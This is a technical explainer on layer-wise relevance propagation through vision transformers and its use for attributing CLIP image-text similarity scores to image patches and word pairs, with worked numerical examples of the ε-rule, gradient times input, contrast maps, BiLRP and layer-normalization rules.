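# Layer-wise relevance propagation through vision transformers, and its use on CLIP image-text scores

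## CLIP scores, vision transformers and the idea of relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It divides the output value among the neurons of the last layer, then divides their shares among the neurons of the layer before, and so on back to the input. For an image, the resulting shares form a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for older kinds of image classifier. Researchers have since adapted it to transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many image models. CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, uses one of these image models as half of its system. Applied to CLIP, LRP splits an image-text score among the regions of the image.

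### CLIP and its score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both embeddings have the same length. OpenAI trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a text, and training raises the similarity of the N true pairs while lowering that of the others. The trained model can classify images into categories it never had labels for. A user embeds the category names as texts and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

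The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. With v for the image embedding and t for the text embedding,

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖),

where v · t multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and the score is 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1. During training Radford and colleagues multiplied it by a learned factor, which they kept from rising above 100 because training otherwise became unstable. People often report CLIP scores as the cosine times 100, so that 0.245 becomes 24.5.

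The two encoders exchange no information before this last step, so the image encoder performs the same computation on a photograph whether the text is "a dog" or "a sofa". Any text-specific part of an explanation must therefore enter through the text embedding, at the end of the network.

### From patches to the image embedding

Radford and colleagues tried both convolutional networks and vision transformers as CLIP's image encoder. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). CLIP's version follows theirs closely but adds one normalization step before the first block.

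The network first cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a patch embedding. This vector is a token, the unit on which a transformer works. The network adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector that depends only on where the patch sits. Without it, the model would have no information about how the patches are arranged. In one of Dosovitskiy and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, position embeddings raised accuracy from 61.4% to 64.2%.

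The model adds one more token, CLS (for "class"), to the front of the sequence. It starts as the same learned vector for every image. CLIP normalizes its final state, projects it linearly and uses the result as the image embedding. The final states of the 196 patch tokens do not directly affect the score. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead works about as well with a suitable learning rate, so the CLS token is a design choice. In CLIP's vision transformers, though, relevance enters the stack of blocks through this token on its way back.

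Between input and output lies a stack of identical blocks, twelve of them in the "Base" size, where every token is a vector of 768 numbers. Writing T for the whole set of tokens that enters a block, the block computes

U = T + Attention(LN(T)),

T′ = U + MLP(LN(U)).

LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. MLP is the feed-forward layer, which applies a linear map to a wider vector (3,072 entries in the Base size), a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and a linear map back to the original width. The terms "T +" and "U +" are skip connections, which carry each token past the operation unchanged and add the operation's result to it.

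Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. From every token the network computes three vectors by linear maps: a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a matching score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV.

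Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the number of entries in a query, and row i of A holds the weights with which token i mixes the values of all tokens. Suppose the CLS token's scaled matching scores with two patches are 1.10 and 0, ignoring its match with itself. Their exponentials are about 3 and 1, so the weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. If one entry of the value vectors is 4 for the first patch and −2 for the second, the CLS token receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5 in that entry. A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The Base size has twelve heads, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, and a final linear map merges their outputs.

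The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so everything its final state contains about a particular photograph came in through attention. Patch tokens also mix with each other from the first block onward, so by the later blocks each one holds information about other parts of the image. A map drawn from the last block would assign shares of the score to tokens that no longer stand for one patch each, which is why relevance propagation traces the score all the way back to the input.

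The patch embedding, the query, key and value maps, the two matrices of the feed-forward layer, and the final projection are all linear. The other steps are nonlinear because layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the token, attention multiplies weights by values when both depend on the input, and the cosine divides by the length of the embedding. LRP has a natural rule for the linear steps, and most of the disagreement in the literature concerns the nonlinear ones.

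### What a map of the score should contain

Suppose a photograph of a dog and a cat on a sofa has a score of 24.5 for the text "a photo of a dog". A saliency map gives each image patch a number for how much it contributes to that score. The attention weights can't provide this on their own, because they are the same for the text "a photo of a cat". *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) makes the corresponding point about classifiers, where attention is not specific to a class.

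"Account for" can mean two things. One is how much the score changes when a patch is removed. Leave-one-out measures this directly by blanking each of the 196 patches in turn, rerunning the model and recording the change. This is slow when the input has many parts. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) also point out, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, that in a nonlinear network the result depends strongly on how much of the input one removes at a time. Their occlusion maps were scattered when they used small grey squares, and only larger squares brought out the main subject.

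In the other sense, a method divides the score being explained among neurons, tokens or pixels, and the relevance of each is its share. Bach and colleagues treat positive relevance as evidence for the thing the network detects and negative relevance as evidence against it. Computing these shares takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of patches. However, Ancona and colleagues note that the shares are not directly tied to any measured change in the output.

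### Conservation and the ε-rule

What LRP demands of such a division is conservation. The relevance leaving a layer must equal the relevance that entered it, all the way down:

f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾.

Here f(x) is the output to be explained, each sum runs over the neurons of one layer, and layer 1 is the input. Bach and colleagues express this through messages. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ sends a message to each neuron i that feeds it. These messages must add up to Rⱼ, and each neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. Other attribution methods also require the input shares to add up to the output, a property called completeness or efficiency. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) describes LRP's version as a particularly strong form because it applies to every layer, component or even neuron, not only to the network's input and output.

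Bach and colleagues were explicit that this is a set of constraints and leaves open how large each message should be. For a linear layer, where neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, the obvious choice is to divide its relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. That is the ε-rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ.

The number ε is small and positive. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function that acts on one neuron at a time.

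A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases shows the rule at work. Let the inputs be x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, and let

h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ = 3,

h₂ = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 2,

y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 4.

With ε set to zero, the calculation starts with a relevance of 4 at the output. The first hidden neuron contributed 6 to y and the second −2, so these are their relevances, and they add up to 4. One layer further down, the relevance of 6 at h₁ is divided among its inputs. They contributed 2, 2 and −1 to its value of 3, so they receive 4, 4 and −2. The second neuron's relevance of −2 is divided in the same way. Its inputs contributed 2, −1 and 1 to its value of 2, so they receive −2, 1 and −1.

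| Input | Value | Relevance through h₁ | Relevance through h₂ | Total relevance | Gradient of y | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x₃ | 1 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Sum | | 6 | −2 | 4 | | 4 |

The input x₂ lowers h₂, and h₂ lowers the output, so x₂ gets positive relevance through h₂. The totals 2, 5 and −3 add up to the score of 4. Because the layers are linear and have no biases, these totals are also the leave-one-out effects, and the two meanings of "account for" give the same numbers. For example, setting x₂ to zero lowers y by 5, from 4 to −1.

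The stabilizer ε limits the size of relevance scores when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4.9 to a neuron with value 0.1 and relevance 1, the plain proportional rule gives them scores of 50 and −49. These sum to 1, but they are so large that they would obscure everything else on the map. Setting ε = 0.1 doubles the denominator, which reduces the scores to 25 and −24.5. These sum to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost.

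Biases cause a similar loss. If the output neuron in the example has a bias of 1, then y = 5. The three inputs still receive 2, 5 and −3, and the remaining 1 belongs to the bias. Relevance that a method assigns to a bias or constant term and does not pass on to the inputs is called absorbed relevance. Bach and colleagues give the fraction that survives a layer as 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ for each neuron, which here is 1 − 1/5. Treating the bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of one, as Achtibat and colleagues read the original formulation, formally preserves conservation, but the map over the image is still short by the bias's share. Transformers have biases throughout. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, therefore expect the input relevances to match the score exactly only when all biases are set to zero, and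 they suggest using this to check that an implementation is correct.

Linear layers can also use rules other than the ε-rule. Arras and colleagues report that the ε-rule has worked well for text, but that rules treating positive and negative contributions differently have worked better for image models, especially convolutional ones.

### Gradient times input

The last two columns of the table reach the same numbers by another route. The gradient of y with respect to an input is the rate at which y changes when that input changes slightly. Multiplying it by the input's value gives the attribution known as gradient times input:

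Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Ancona and colleagues explain the difference between the gradient and the product of gradient and input with an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are what the investor needs to decide where to put the next dollar. But if the investor put 1,000 dollars into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 100. Finding each input's share of a score likewise requires the products, not the gradients alone.

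That the product agrees with the ε-rule in a linear network follows from the chain rule of calculus, as Arras and colleagues set out. At the output the two agree trivially, since the gradient of f with respect to itself is 1 and the product is f. Now suppose they agree at some layer, so that Rⱼ = zⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ for each neuron j, or equivalently ∂f/∂zⱼ = Rⱼ/zⱼ. The chain rule gives the gradient one layer below as ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ. Multiply by xᵢ and substitute:

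xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The right-hand side is the ε-rule with ε = 0, and the same argument applies at each earlier layer, down to the input. The gradient version is also easier to implement, because it involves no division and so needs no stabilizer, and every deep-learning library already computes gradients.

Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues showed in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) that the equality between the ε-rule and gradient times input holds with biases, as long as they stay in the denominator, and with piecewise linear activation functions. A common example is the rectifier, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both methods assign zero when the rectifier is inactive and pass everything on when it is active. More generally, Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input uses the slope g′(z) at each nonlinearity g, while the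 ε-rule uses the ratio g(z)/z. The two methods therefore differ wherever the slope and ratio differ, as they do for the curved GELU of a vision transformer.

Ali and colleagues used this connection to check whether each component of a transformer conserves relevance, treating gradient times input as a relevance rule. They found that conservation fails badly in the attention heads and layer normalization. The special rules for transformers start from these two failures.

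### A map that conserves and explains nothing

Conservation gives the numbers on a map a scale: a patch with relevance 3 out of a score of 24.5 has an eighth of it. It does not determine which patch gets the 3. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate this with a map that spreads the score evenly over all d pixels:

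R_p = f(x) / d.

Dividing the score of 24.5 evenly over the 196 patches of the dog-and-cat photograph gives each patch 0.125. These values sum exactly to the score, but they would be the same for any other photograph with that score, wherever the dog was and even if there was no dog. Their second example also conserves the score, by putting all of it on the first pixel and zero everywhere else. Requiring conservation at every layer does not rule out the even map either. If each neuron in a fully connected network divides its relevance equally among the neurons that feed it, every layer conserves relevance and the result at the input is the even map.

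Bach and colleagues had already conceded that a decomposition satisfying their equation is neither unique nor necessarily meaningful. Their own counterexample, which is harder to spot by eye, divides the score in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignores the sign. In the three-input network, the contributions 2, 5 and −3 would become relevances of 0.8, 2.0 and 1.2. These sum to 4, and the largest share goes to the right input. But x₃, which lowers the score by 3, now appears as evidence for it and gets more relevance than x₁.

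The error is easy to see in a network this small because the true contributions are known. They are unknown for a CLIP encoder, so a map's faithfulness (how well it predicts changes in the score when parts of the image are altered) has to be tested separately from its conservation.

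## Starting the backward pass at the cosine similarity

The backward pass through CLIP starts from the cosine s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖), and its first step divides this number among the entries of the image embedding v. An explanation of the image keeps the text fixed, so the text embedding t is a list of constants and receives no relevance. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which proposes a gradient-based heatmap for CLIP, sets up the task in the same way and treats the score as a function of the image features for one given text. With t̂ = t/‖t‖ for the text embedding scaled to length 1,

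s = Σₖ vₖt̂ₖ / ‖v‖.

The norm ‖v‖ depends on every entry of v, so the gradient of the cosine similarity includes a term for the change in ‖v‖. If ‖v‖ were constant too, the similarity would be a linear layer with weights t̂ₖ/‖v‖, and the ε-rule would give entry k the share vₖt̂ₖ/‖v‖.

### Why gradient times input sums to zero

Multiplying v by any positive number multiplies both the dot product and the length of v by that number, so the cosine s stays the same. The rate of change of s along v is therefore zero. That rate is v · ∇s = Σₖ vₖ · ∂s/∂vₖ, which is the sum of the gradient-times-input values, so these values add up to zero for every image and text, however high the score.

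The quotient rule shows where the relevance goes:

vₖ · ∂s/∂vₖ = vₖt̂ₖ/‖v‖ − s · vₖ²/‖v‖².

Added over all entries, the terms vₖt̂ₖ/‖v‖ give s. The correction terms give −s, because the squared entries sum to ‖v‖².

For v = (3, 4) and t = (1, 0), the length of v is 5 and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The correction is 0.6 × 9/25 = 0.216 for the first entry and 0.6 × 16/25 = 0.384 for the second. Gradient times input therefore gives 0.6 − 0.216 = 0.384 and 0 − 0.384 = −0.384, which sum to 0 instead of 0.6. LRP can avoid this by holding ‖v‖ constant at 5 during the backward pass, which removes the correction.

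| Entry | Value | Gradient times input | Norm held constant | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3 | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| v₂ | 4 | −0.384 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sum | | 0 | 0.6 | |

The leave-one-out column shows that the correction reflects a real effect. Setting v₂ to zero raises the cosine from 0.6 to 1, because the remaining embedding points exactly along the text embedding. So v₂ lowers the score by lengthening the image embedding in a direction that the text doesn't share. Gradient times input gives v₂ a negative value for this effect. With the norm held constant, v₂ gets zero, but the values sum to the cosine, 0.6.

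In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) give some evidence of how much the correction matters in real CLIP models, though for components inside the network rather than patches. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the final CLS state as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, and computed each direction's relevance as its activation times its gradient. Their formula contains the same kind of correction, which reduces a direction's relevance when the score is high and the direction aligns with the image embedding. They neglect the bias of the final layer normalization, and with that simplification the scaling argument applies here too. The relevance values then sum to zero if the sum also includes the autoencoder's constant term and the part of the CLS state that it fails to reconstruct.

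They took 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and switched off the ten most relevant components one by one. Ranking components by activation times alignment with the text, without the correction, did about as well as ranking them by the gradient. When they started with every component off and restored the most relevant ones first, the simpler ranking often did worse. They suggest that interactions between components matter more in the early steps of that test. The simpler ranking also ignores the length of each component's vector after projection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. Still, the results give a reason not to assume that the version with the right total is the more faithful one.

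### From the embedding to the patches

The image embedding is a linear projection of the normalized final CLS state with no bias, so the ε-rule passes all the relevance back to that state. Suppose the normalized state is c = (1, 2) and the projection computes v₁ = c₁ + c₂ = 3 and v₂ = 2c₂ = 4. The relevance of 0.6 at v₁ splits 1 to 2, so c₁ receives 0.2 and c₂ receives 0.4.

The final layer normalization, just before the projection, loses relevance in a similar way because it also divides by a quantity that depends on its input. If the backward pass held only ‖v‖ constant, rescaling the CLS state would still leave v unchanged, apart from the bias, and the gradient-times-input values on that state would again sum to zero. A conservative backward pass therefore has to hold both ‖v‖ and the layer normalization's divisor constant.

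All the relevance is now on the CLS token, and the final states of the patches have none. Patches can receive relevance in the last block only through attention, because only attention mixes tokens. The feed-forward layer keeps relevance on the CLS token, and the skip connection around attention passes part of it to that token's earlier state.

For the CLS token, attention outputs Σᵢ AᵢVᵢ, where Aᵢ is the weight on token i and Vᵢ is that token's value vector. If the rule treats the weights as constants, each token receives relevance in proportion to its term in this sum. In the earlier example with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 4 and −2, the two patches contributed 3 and −0.5 to an output of 2.5. If that output has a relevance of 0.5, the patches receive 0.6 and −0.1. A patch also affects the weights through its key, and rules that propagate relevance through the softmax also account for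 this effect.

The same quantity appears in gradient methods. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) proves that the derivative of the score with respect to Aᵢ equals the dot product of Vᵢ with the gradient at the attention output. Multiplying this derivative by Aᵢ gives the gradient-times-input share that token i receives through its values.

A method could stop here and draw the map from the last block. *Grad-ECLIP* uses the skip connections to write the image embedding as an approximate sum of layer contributions, which splits the score into partial scores. It then expresses the last layer's partial score as a function of the CLS token's attention output. LRP continues back through the eleven earlier blocks in the Base size. In those blocks, the relevance returned to the CLS token can still reach patches through attention, and the relevance already on patch tokens can move to other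 patches.

### The map is linear in the text vector

Once the forward pass has run, the coefficients of the ε-rule are fixed numbers. They depend on the image and the model's weights, but not on the relevance that arrives from above. Doubling the incoming relevance doubles the outgoing relevance, and the results from two starting points add. The whole journey from the embedding to the patches is therefore one matrix multiplication:

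R_p = Σₖ M_pk · t̂ₖ.

Here R_p is the relevance of patch p, and M_pk is the share of vₖ/‖v‖ that the backward pass assigns to that patch. The matrix M is the same for every text. It follows that, for two texts A and B,

R(A) − R(B) = M t̂_A − M t̂_B = M(t̂_A − t̂_B).

Subtracting the relevance map for s_B from the map for s_A gives the same result as one backward pass from the score difference s_A − s_B. If both maps conserve their scores, the difference map sums to s_A − s_B. If biases absorb some relevance, the map's sum is s_A − s_B minus the difference between the amounts absorbed for A and for B.

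Let v = (3, 4), and let text A be (1, 0) and text B be (0, 1), so their scores are 0.6 and 0.8. With the norm held constant, the relevance is (0.6, 0) for A and (0, 0.8) for B. Subtracting B's relevance from A's gives (0.6, −0.8), which sums to −0.2, the difference between their scores. One layer down, at the normalized CLS state c = (1, 2), the relevance is (0.2, 0.4) for A and (0, 0.8) for B. The difference there is (0.2, −0.4), which also sums to −0.2.

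Gradient times input is also linear in t̂, but the difference between two of its maps still sums to zero. The maps here are (0.384, −0.384) for A and (−0.288, 0.288) for B, so their difference is (0.672, −0.672). This is much closer to the conserved difference, (0.6, −0.8), than the two methods' maps were to each other for text A alone, because the correction is now proportional to the score difference of −0.2 instead of A's full score of 0.6. When two texts have similar scores, holding the norm constant at the cosine changes the pattern of their contrast map only a little.

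The γ-rule preserves this linearity inside the image encoder, because its extra weight for positive contributions there depends only on the model and the image. Applying the rule at the cosine itself would break linearity, because the weights there are the entries of the text vector and the rule would favour the positive ones. A nonzero ε at that step would also break it slightly. Methods that discard negative values lose linearity as well. Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), as Cui and Fan describe it, keeps only the positive gradients of the attention weights. If one weight has a gradient of 2 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", clipping them separately gives 2 and 0, a difference of 2, whereas the gradient of the score difference is 3. A GAE map for "dog rather than cat" therefore depends on whether the user subtracts before or after clipping.

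The linearity does not extend to the words either, because the text encoder is nonlinear. Its embedding of "a dog and a cat" need not be the sum of its embeddings of "a dog" and "a cat", so the relevance map for the full phrase need not be the sum of the maps for the two shorter ones.

### Raw score, contrast or probability

In CLIP, even an image and an unrelated text score well above zero. A conserved relevance map sums to the raw score, so it must distribute this shared baseline over the patches along with the part specific to the text. The table gives invented relevances for three regions of the photograph of a dog and a cat on a sofa, under three prompts. Scores are cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

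| Region | "a photo of a dog" | "a photo of a cat" | "a photo" | Dog minus cat | Dog minus "a photo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Cat | 6.5 | 11 | 5 | −4.5 | 1.5 |
| Sofa | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 24.5 | 23 | 16 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The raw map for "a photo of a dog" gives the sofa 6 of the 24.5 points, about a quarter of the score. The sofa gets the same 6 for every prompt, so this doesn't mean that the model uses it as evidence of a dog. Either contrast removes this contribution. The raw map correctly shows where the 24.5 comes from, but not why this text fits the image better than another one.

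In the table, subtracting the cat prompt turns the cat region negative and removes features that support both animals, such as fur, while subtracting the neutral prompt keeps those features and leaves the cat with a small positive value. The result depends on the wording of the neutral prompt, since "a photo" has its own embedding. When labeling a component, Dreyer and colleagues similarly subtract its similarity to an empty prompt from its similarity to each candidate label, so a label gets a negative score if the empty prompt fits better. They also use this difference to find relevant components that match none of the expected labels well. Their attributions, however, explain the raw cosine.

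A third possible target is the probability that CLIP assigns to a prompt when it classifies an image. The model multiplies the cosines by its learned factor and applies a softmax over the prompts. With the factor at its ceiling of 100, the scores in the table are the inputs to that softmax. For dog against cat alone, the probability of "dog" is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82.

For two prompts, the gradient of the softmax probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score difference. If the backward pass starts from this gradient and holds the norms constant as before, the probability map is the dog-minus-cat map multiplied by 0.82 × 0.18 ≈ 0.15. It has the same pattern but sums to about 0.22, so it doesn't conserve the probability of 0.82. The factor also shrinks as the model becomes more certain. At p = 0.999 it is about 0.001, and the map nearly vanishes even though the evidence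 for the dog has grown.

With more prompts, the derivative is p_A times the difference between the map for A and the probability-weighted average of all the maps. Adding or removing a competing prompt can therefore change the pattern as well as the scale. Any part that is identical for all prompts still cancels, as it does in a simple contrast. For two prompts, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal the score difference of 1.5, so the contrast can be used directly to explain the classification. The contrast conserves this difference and doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident.

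### Attributing the score to pairs with BiLRP

All these maps treat the text as one fixed vector, so they can't show which word goes with which patch. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP to attribute a similarity to pairs of features, one from each input. A dot product is a sum of products of two embedding entries, so it divides naturally into such pairs. BiLRP runs LRP separately for every entry m of both embeddings and then combines the results. For a patch p and a word w,

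R_pw = Σₘ R_pm · R_wm,

where R_pm is the patch's share of entry m of the image embedding and R_wm is the word's share of entry m of the text embedding.

Suppose the image embedding is (3, 4). Patch 1 contributes (2, 1) and patch 2 contributes (1, 3). The text embedding is (2, 1), with (2, 0) from "dog" and (0, 1) from "sofa". The dot product is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and BiLRP divides it as follows.

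| | "dog" | "sofa" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Patch 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Each row sum equals the relevance that the patch would receive with the text held fixed, as long as the text side conserves relevance too. That relevance is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 for patch 1 and 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 for patch 2, so an ordinary map would show the two patches as equally relevant. The pairs also show that patch 1 matches mainly "dog" and patch 2 mainly "sofa".

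Eberle and colleagues proved that BiLRP conserves the dot product in rectifier networks without biases. When BiLRP gives no extra weight to positive contributions (γ = 0), it reduces to Hessian times product, the pairwise counterpart of gradient times input. They compared BiLRP with Hessian times product on a small network they had trained to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct pairs are known. Hessian times product produced spurious negative contributions, and BiLRP with γ = 0.09 greatly reduced them.

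Unlike a dot product, a cosine doesn't change when either embedding is rescaled, so its Hessian-times-product terms sum to zero by the same argument as before. BiLRP for a CLIP score therefore has to hold the embedding lengths ‖v‖ and ‖t‖ constant and divide the pair relevances by their product.

Transformers have neither rectifiers nor zero biases. Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, extended BiLRP to text transformers by holding the attention weights and normalization factors constant. In SBERT, a model trained to compare sentences, the summed relevance then rose linearly with the sum of the sentence embeddings' activations, whereas the sum from the Hessian version was unrelated to it. They attribute the remaining gap to biases. They also trained a BERT text model to count the nouns that two sentences share, so the correct pairs were known.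 The BiLRP pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for the Hessian version and 0.67 for direct comparison of token embeddings. These results are for text models only. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, applied BiLRP to CLIP, but to its convolutional ResNet-50 encoder and to pairs of images.

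BiLRP needs one backward pass per embedding entry for each input, or 2h passes for embeddings with h entries, while an ordinary map needs only one. Vasileiou and Eberle report that BiLRP takes about two minutes for a pair of sentences with 768-entry embeddings on a P100 graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Eberle and colleagues used a convolutional network whose top layer has 8,192 values for a 128 × 128 pixel image, and added a random projection to 100 dimensions to shorten the computation.

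CLIP's Base-size vision transformers produce embeddings with 512 entries, so one image-text pair takes 1,024 passes. Half of these depend only on the image and, up to the factor 1/‖v‖, yield the matrix M. A user who stores M can explain the same image against any further text without another pass through the image encoder. This saves image passes only if there are more than 512 texts, because an ordinary map takes one image pass per text.

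The two matrices that such a product needs can also be computed without LRP. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. It requires a reference whose similarity to every other input is zero. Its pair values then sum to the score, apart from the numerical error of the averaging, which was 0.001 in one example with 500 steps. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes both methods as products of two matrices that resemble Jacobians, the tables of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

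Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, argue that an explanation of a model like CLIP must include interactions between image and text to be faithful. A user who has fixed the text and only wants to know which patches raise its score can get this from the row sums, so the claim is more convincing when the user wants to know which words the patches match. Their method masks parts of both inputs, reruns the model and fits values for single tokens and for pairs. With 196 patches and 30 text tokens there are 25,425 pairs, including pairs of two patches or two words. BiLRP covers only the 196 × 30 = 5,880 pairs of a patch and a word, because a dot product never multiplies one entry of the image embedding by another.

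## Layer normalization: why gradients lose relevance and how the rules keep it

CLIP's Base-size vision transformer has 26 layer normalizations: one before the first block, two inside each of the twelve blocks, and one on the final CLS state. Each of them treats every token on its own. For a token with n features x₁, …, xₙ (n = 768 in the Base size), the layer computes the mean and variance of those features,

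m = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ, Var = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)²,

and then

yᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / √(ε + Var), zᵢ = gᵢyᵢ + bᵢ.

The learned scale gᵢ and offset bᵢ are the same for all tokens. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. It differs from the stabilizer in the ε-rule, although the literature writes both as ε.

Ali and colleagues describe the averaging in two ways, neither of which fits the layer normalization of a transformer. In one place, they take the mean and variance over the activations of a channel, and possibly over a minibatch. In another, they divide by the number of tokens in the sequence. Their proof still applies to CLIP, because it only requires that the layer centers a group of numbers and divides them by that group's own standard deviation. In CLIP, the group is the features of one token. This affects the heatmap because averaging over tokens would let the mean carry relevance from one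 patch to another, whereas averaging over features keeps it on the same token.

### The loss under gradient times input

Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues gives the relevance that survives the normalization, leaving aside the scale and offset, when gradient times input serves as the relevance rule:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σᵢ R(yᵢ).

For Var = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bracketed term is 1 − 1/1.000001, or about 0.000001. If the incoming relevance is 24.5, about 0.0000245 passes through. Achtibat and colleagues say that 99% is absorbed for these values, but the formula gives 99.9999%.

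Rescaling a token's features leaves y almost unchanged, so gradients lose relevance here for the same reason that relevance sums to zero at the cosine similarity. The proof treats the layer's two steps, centering and division, separately. Centering is linear and conserves relevance, so all the loss comes from the division. A larger ε would reduce the loss, but even if ε equaled the variance, only half the relevance would remain.

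The proposition is about the sum over a token's features. Single features can keep large values if the positive and negative ones cancel. This does little to help a heatmap, because a patch's relevance is that sum.

The loss recurs at every normalization that relevance passes through, but skip connections carry part of the relevance around most of them. Suppose a token has a relevance of 10 at the end of a block, with 7 assigned to the skip connection and 3 to the feed-forward branch. As relevance is propagated back, the 3 almost vanishes at the normalization at the start of the branch, while the 7 bypasses it. If the 10 were instead split into −2 for the skip connection and 12 for the branch, the token would be left with about −2, and its relevance would change sign. The Base size has 24 such branches, so the sum at the input can be very different from the score.

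The first and last normalizations in CLIP have no skip connection around them. The first acts on each patch embedding after the network has added the position embedding. If the variance there is much larger than ε, gradient times input sums to nearly zero over the features of each patch, so a heatmap drawn at that point would be nearly blank.

### Two rules that keep the relevance

Ali and colleagues hold the standard deviation constant during the backward pass. The factor α = 1/√(ε + Var) becomes a fixed number taken from the forward pass, and the layer without its scale and offset becomes linear:

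y = αCx.

C is the centering matrix, with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying by it subtracts the mean. The ε-rule with its stabilizer at zero then gives what they call the LN-rule:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [ xᵢCᵢⱼ / (xⱼ − m) ] · R(yⱼ).

The factor α appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Each feature receives relevance through its own normalized value and through those of all the other features, because it is part of the mean.

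AttnLRP reaches a simpler formula from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus a linear term. Achtibat and colleagues start from features whose mean is already zero and expand the division at the point where all of them are zero. The slope of one output with respect to a different feature is zero at that point, so each output depends on its own feature alone. The approximation also leaves a remainder. Whether the rule drops the remainder or assigns it to the only available input, that input receives everything:

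R(xⱼ − m) = R(yⱼ).

This is the identity rule. It follows because each output has one input in the expansion, regardless of the size of the error. The expansion approximates the layer poorly. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000, so for a token with variance 1 and a centered feature of 1, the linear term is 1,000 and the remainder is about −999.

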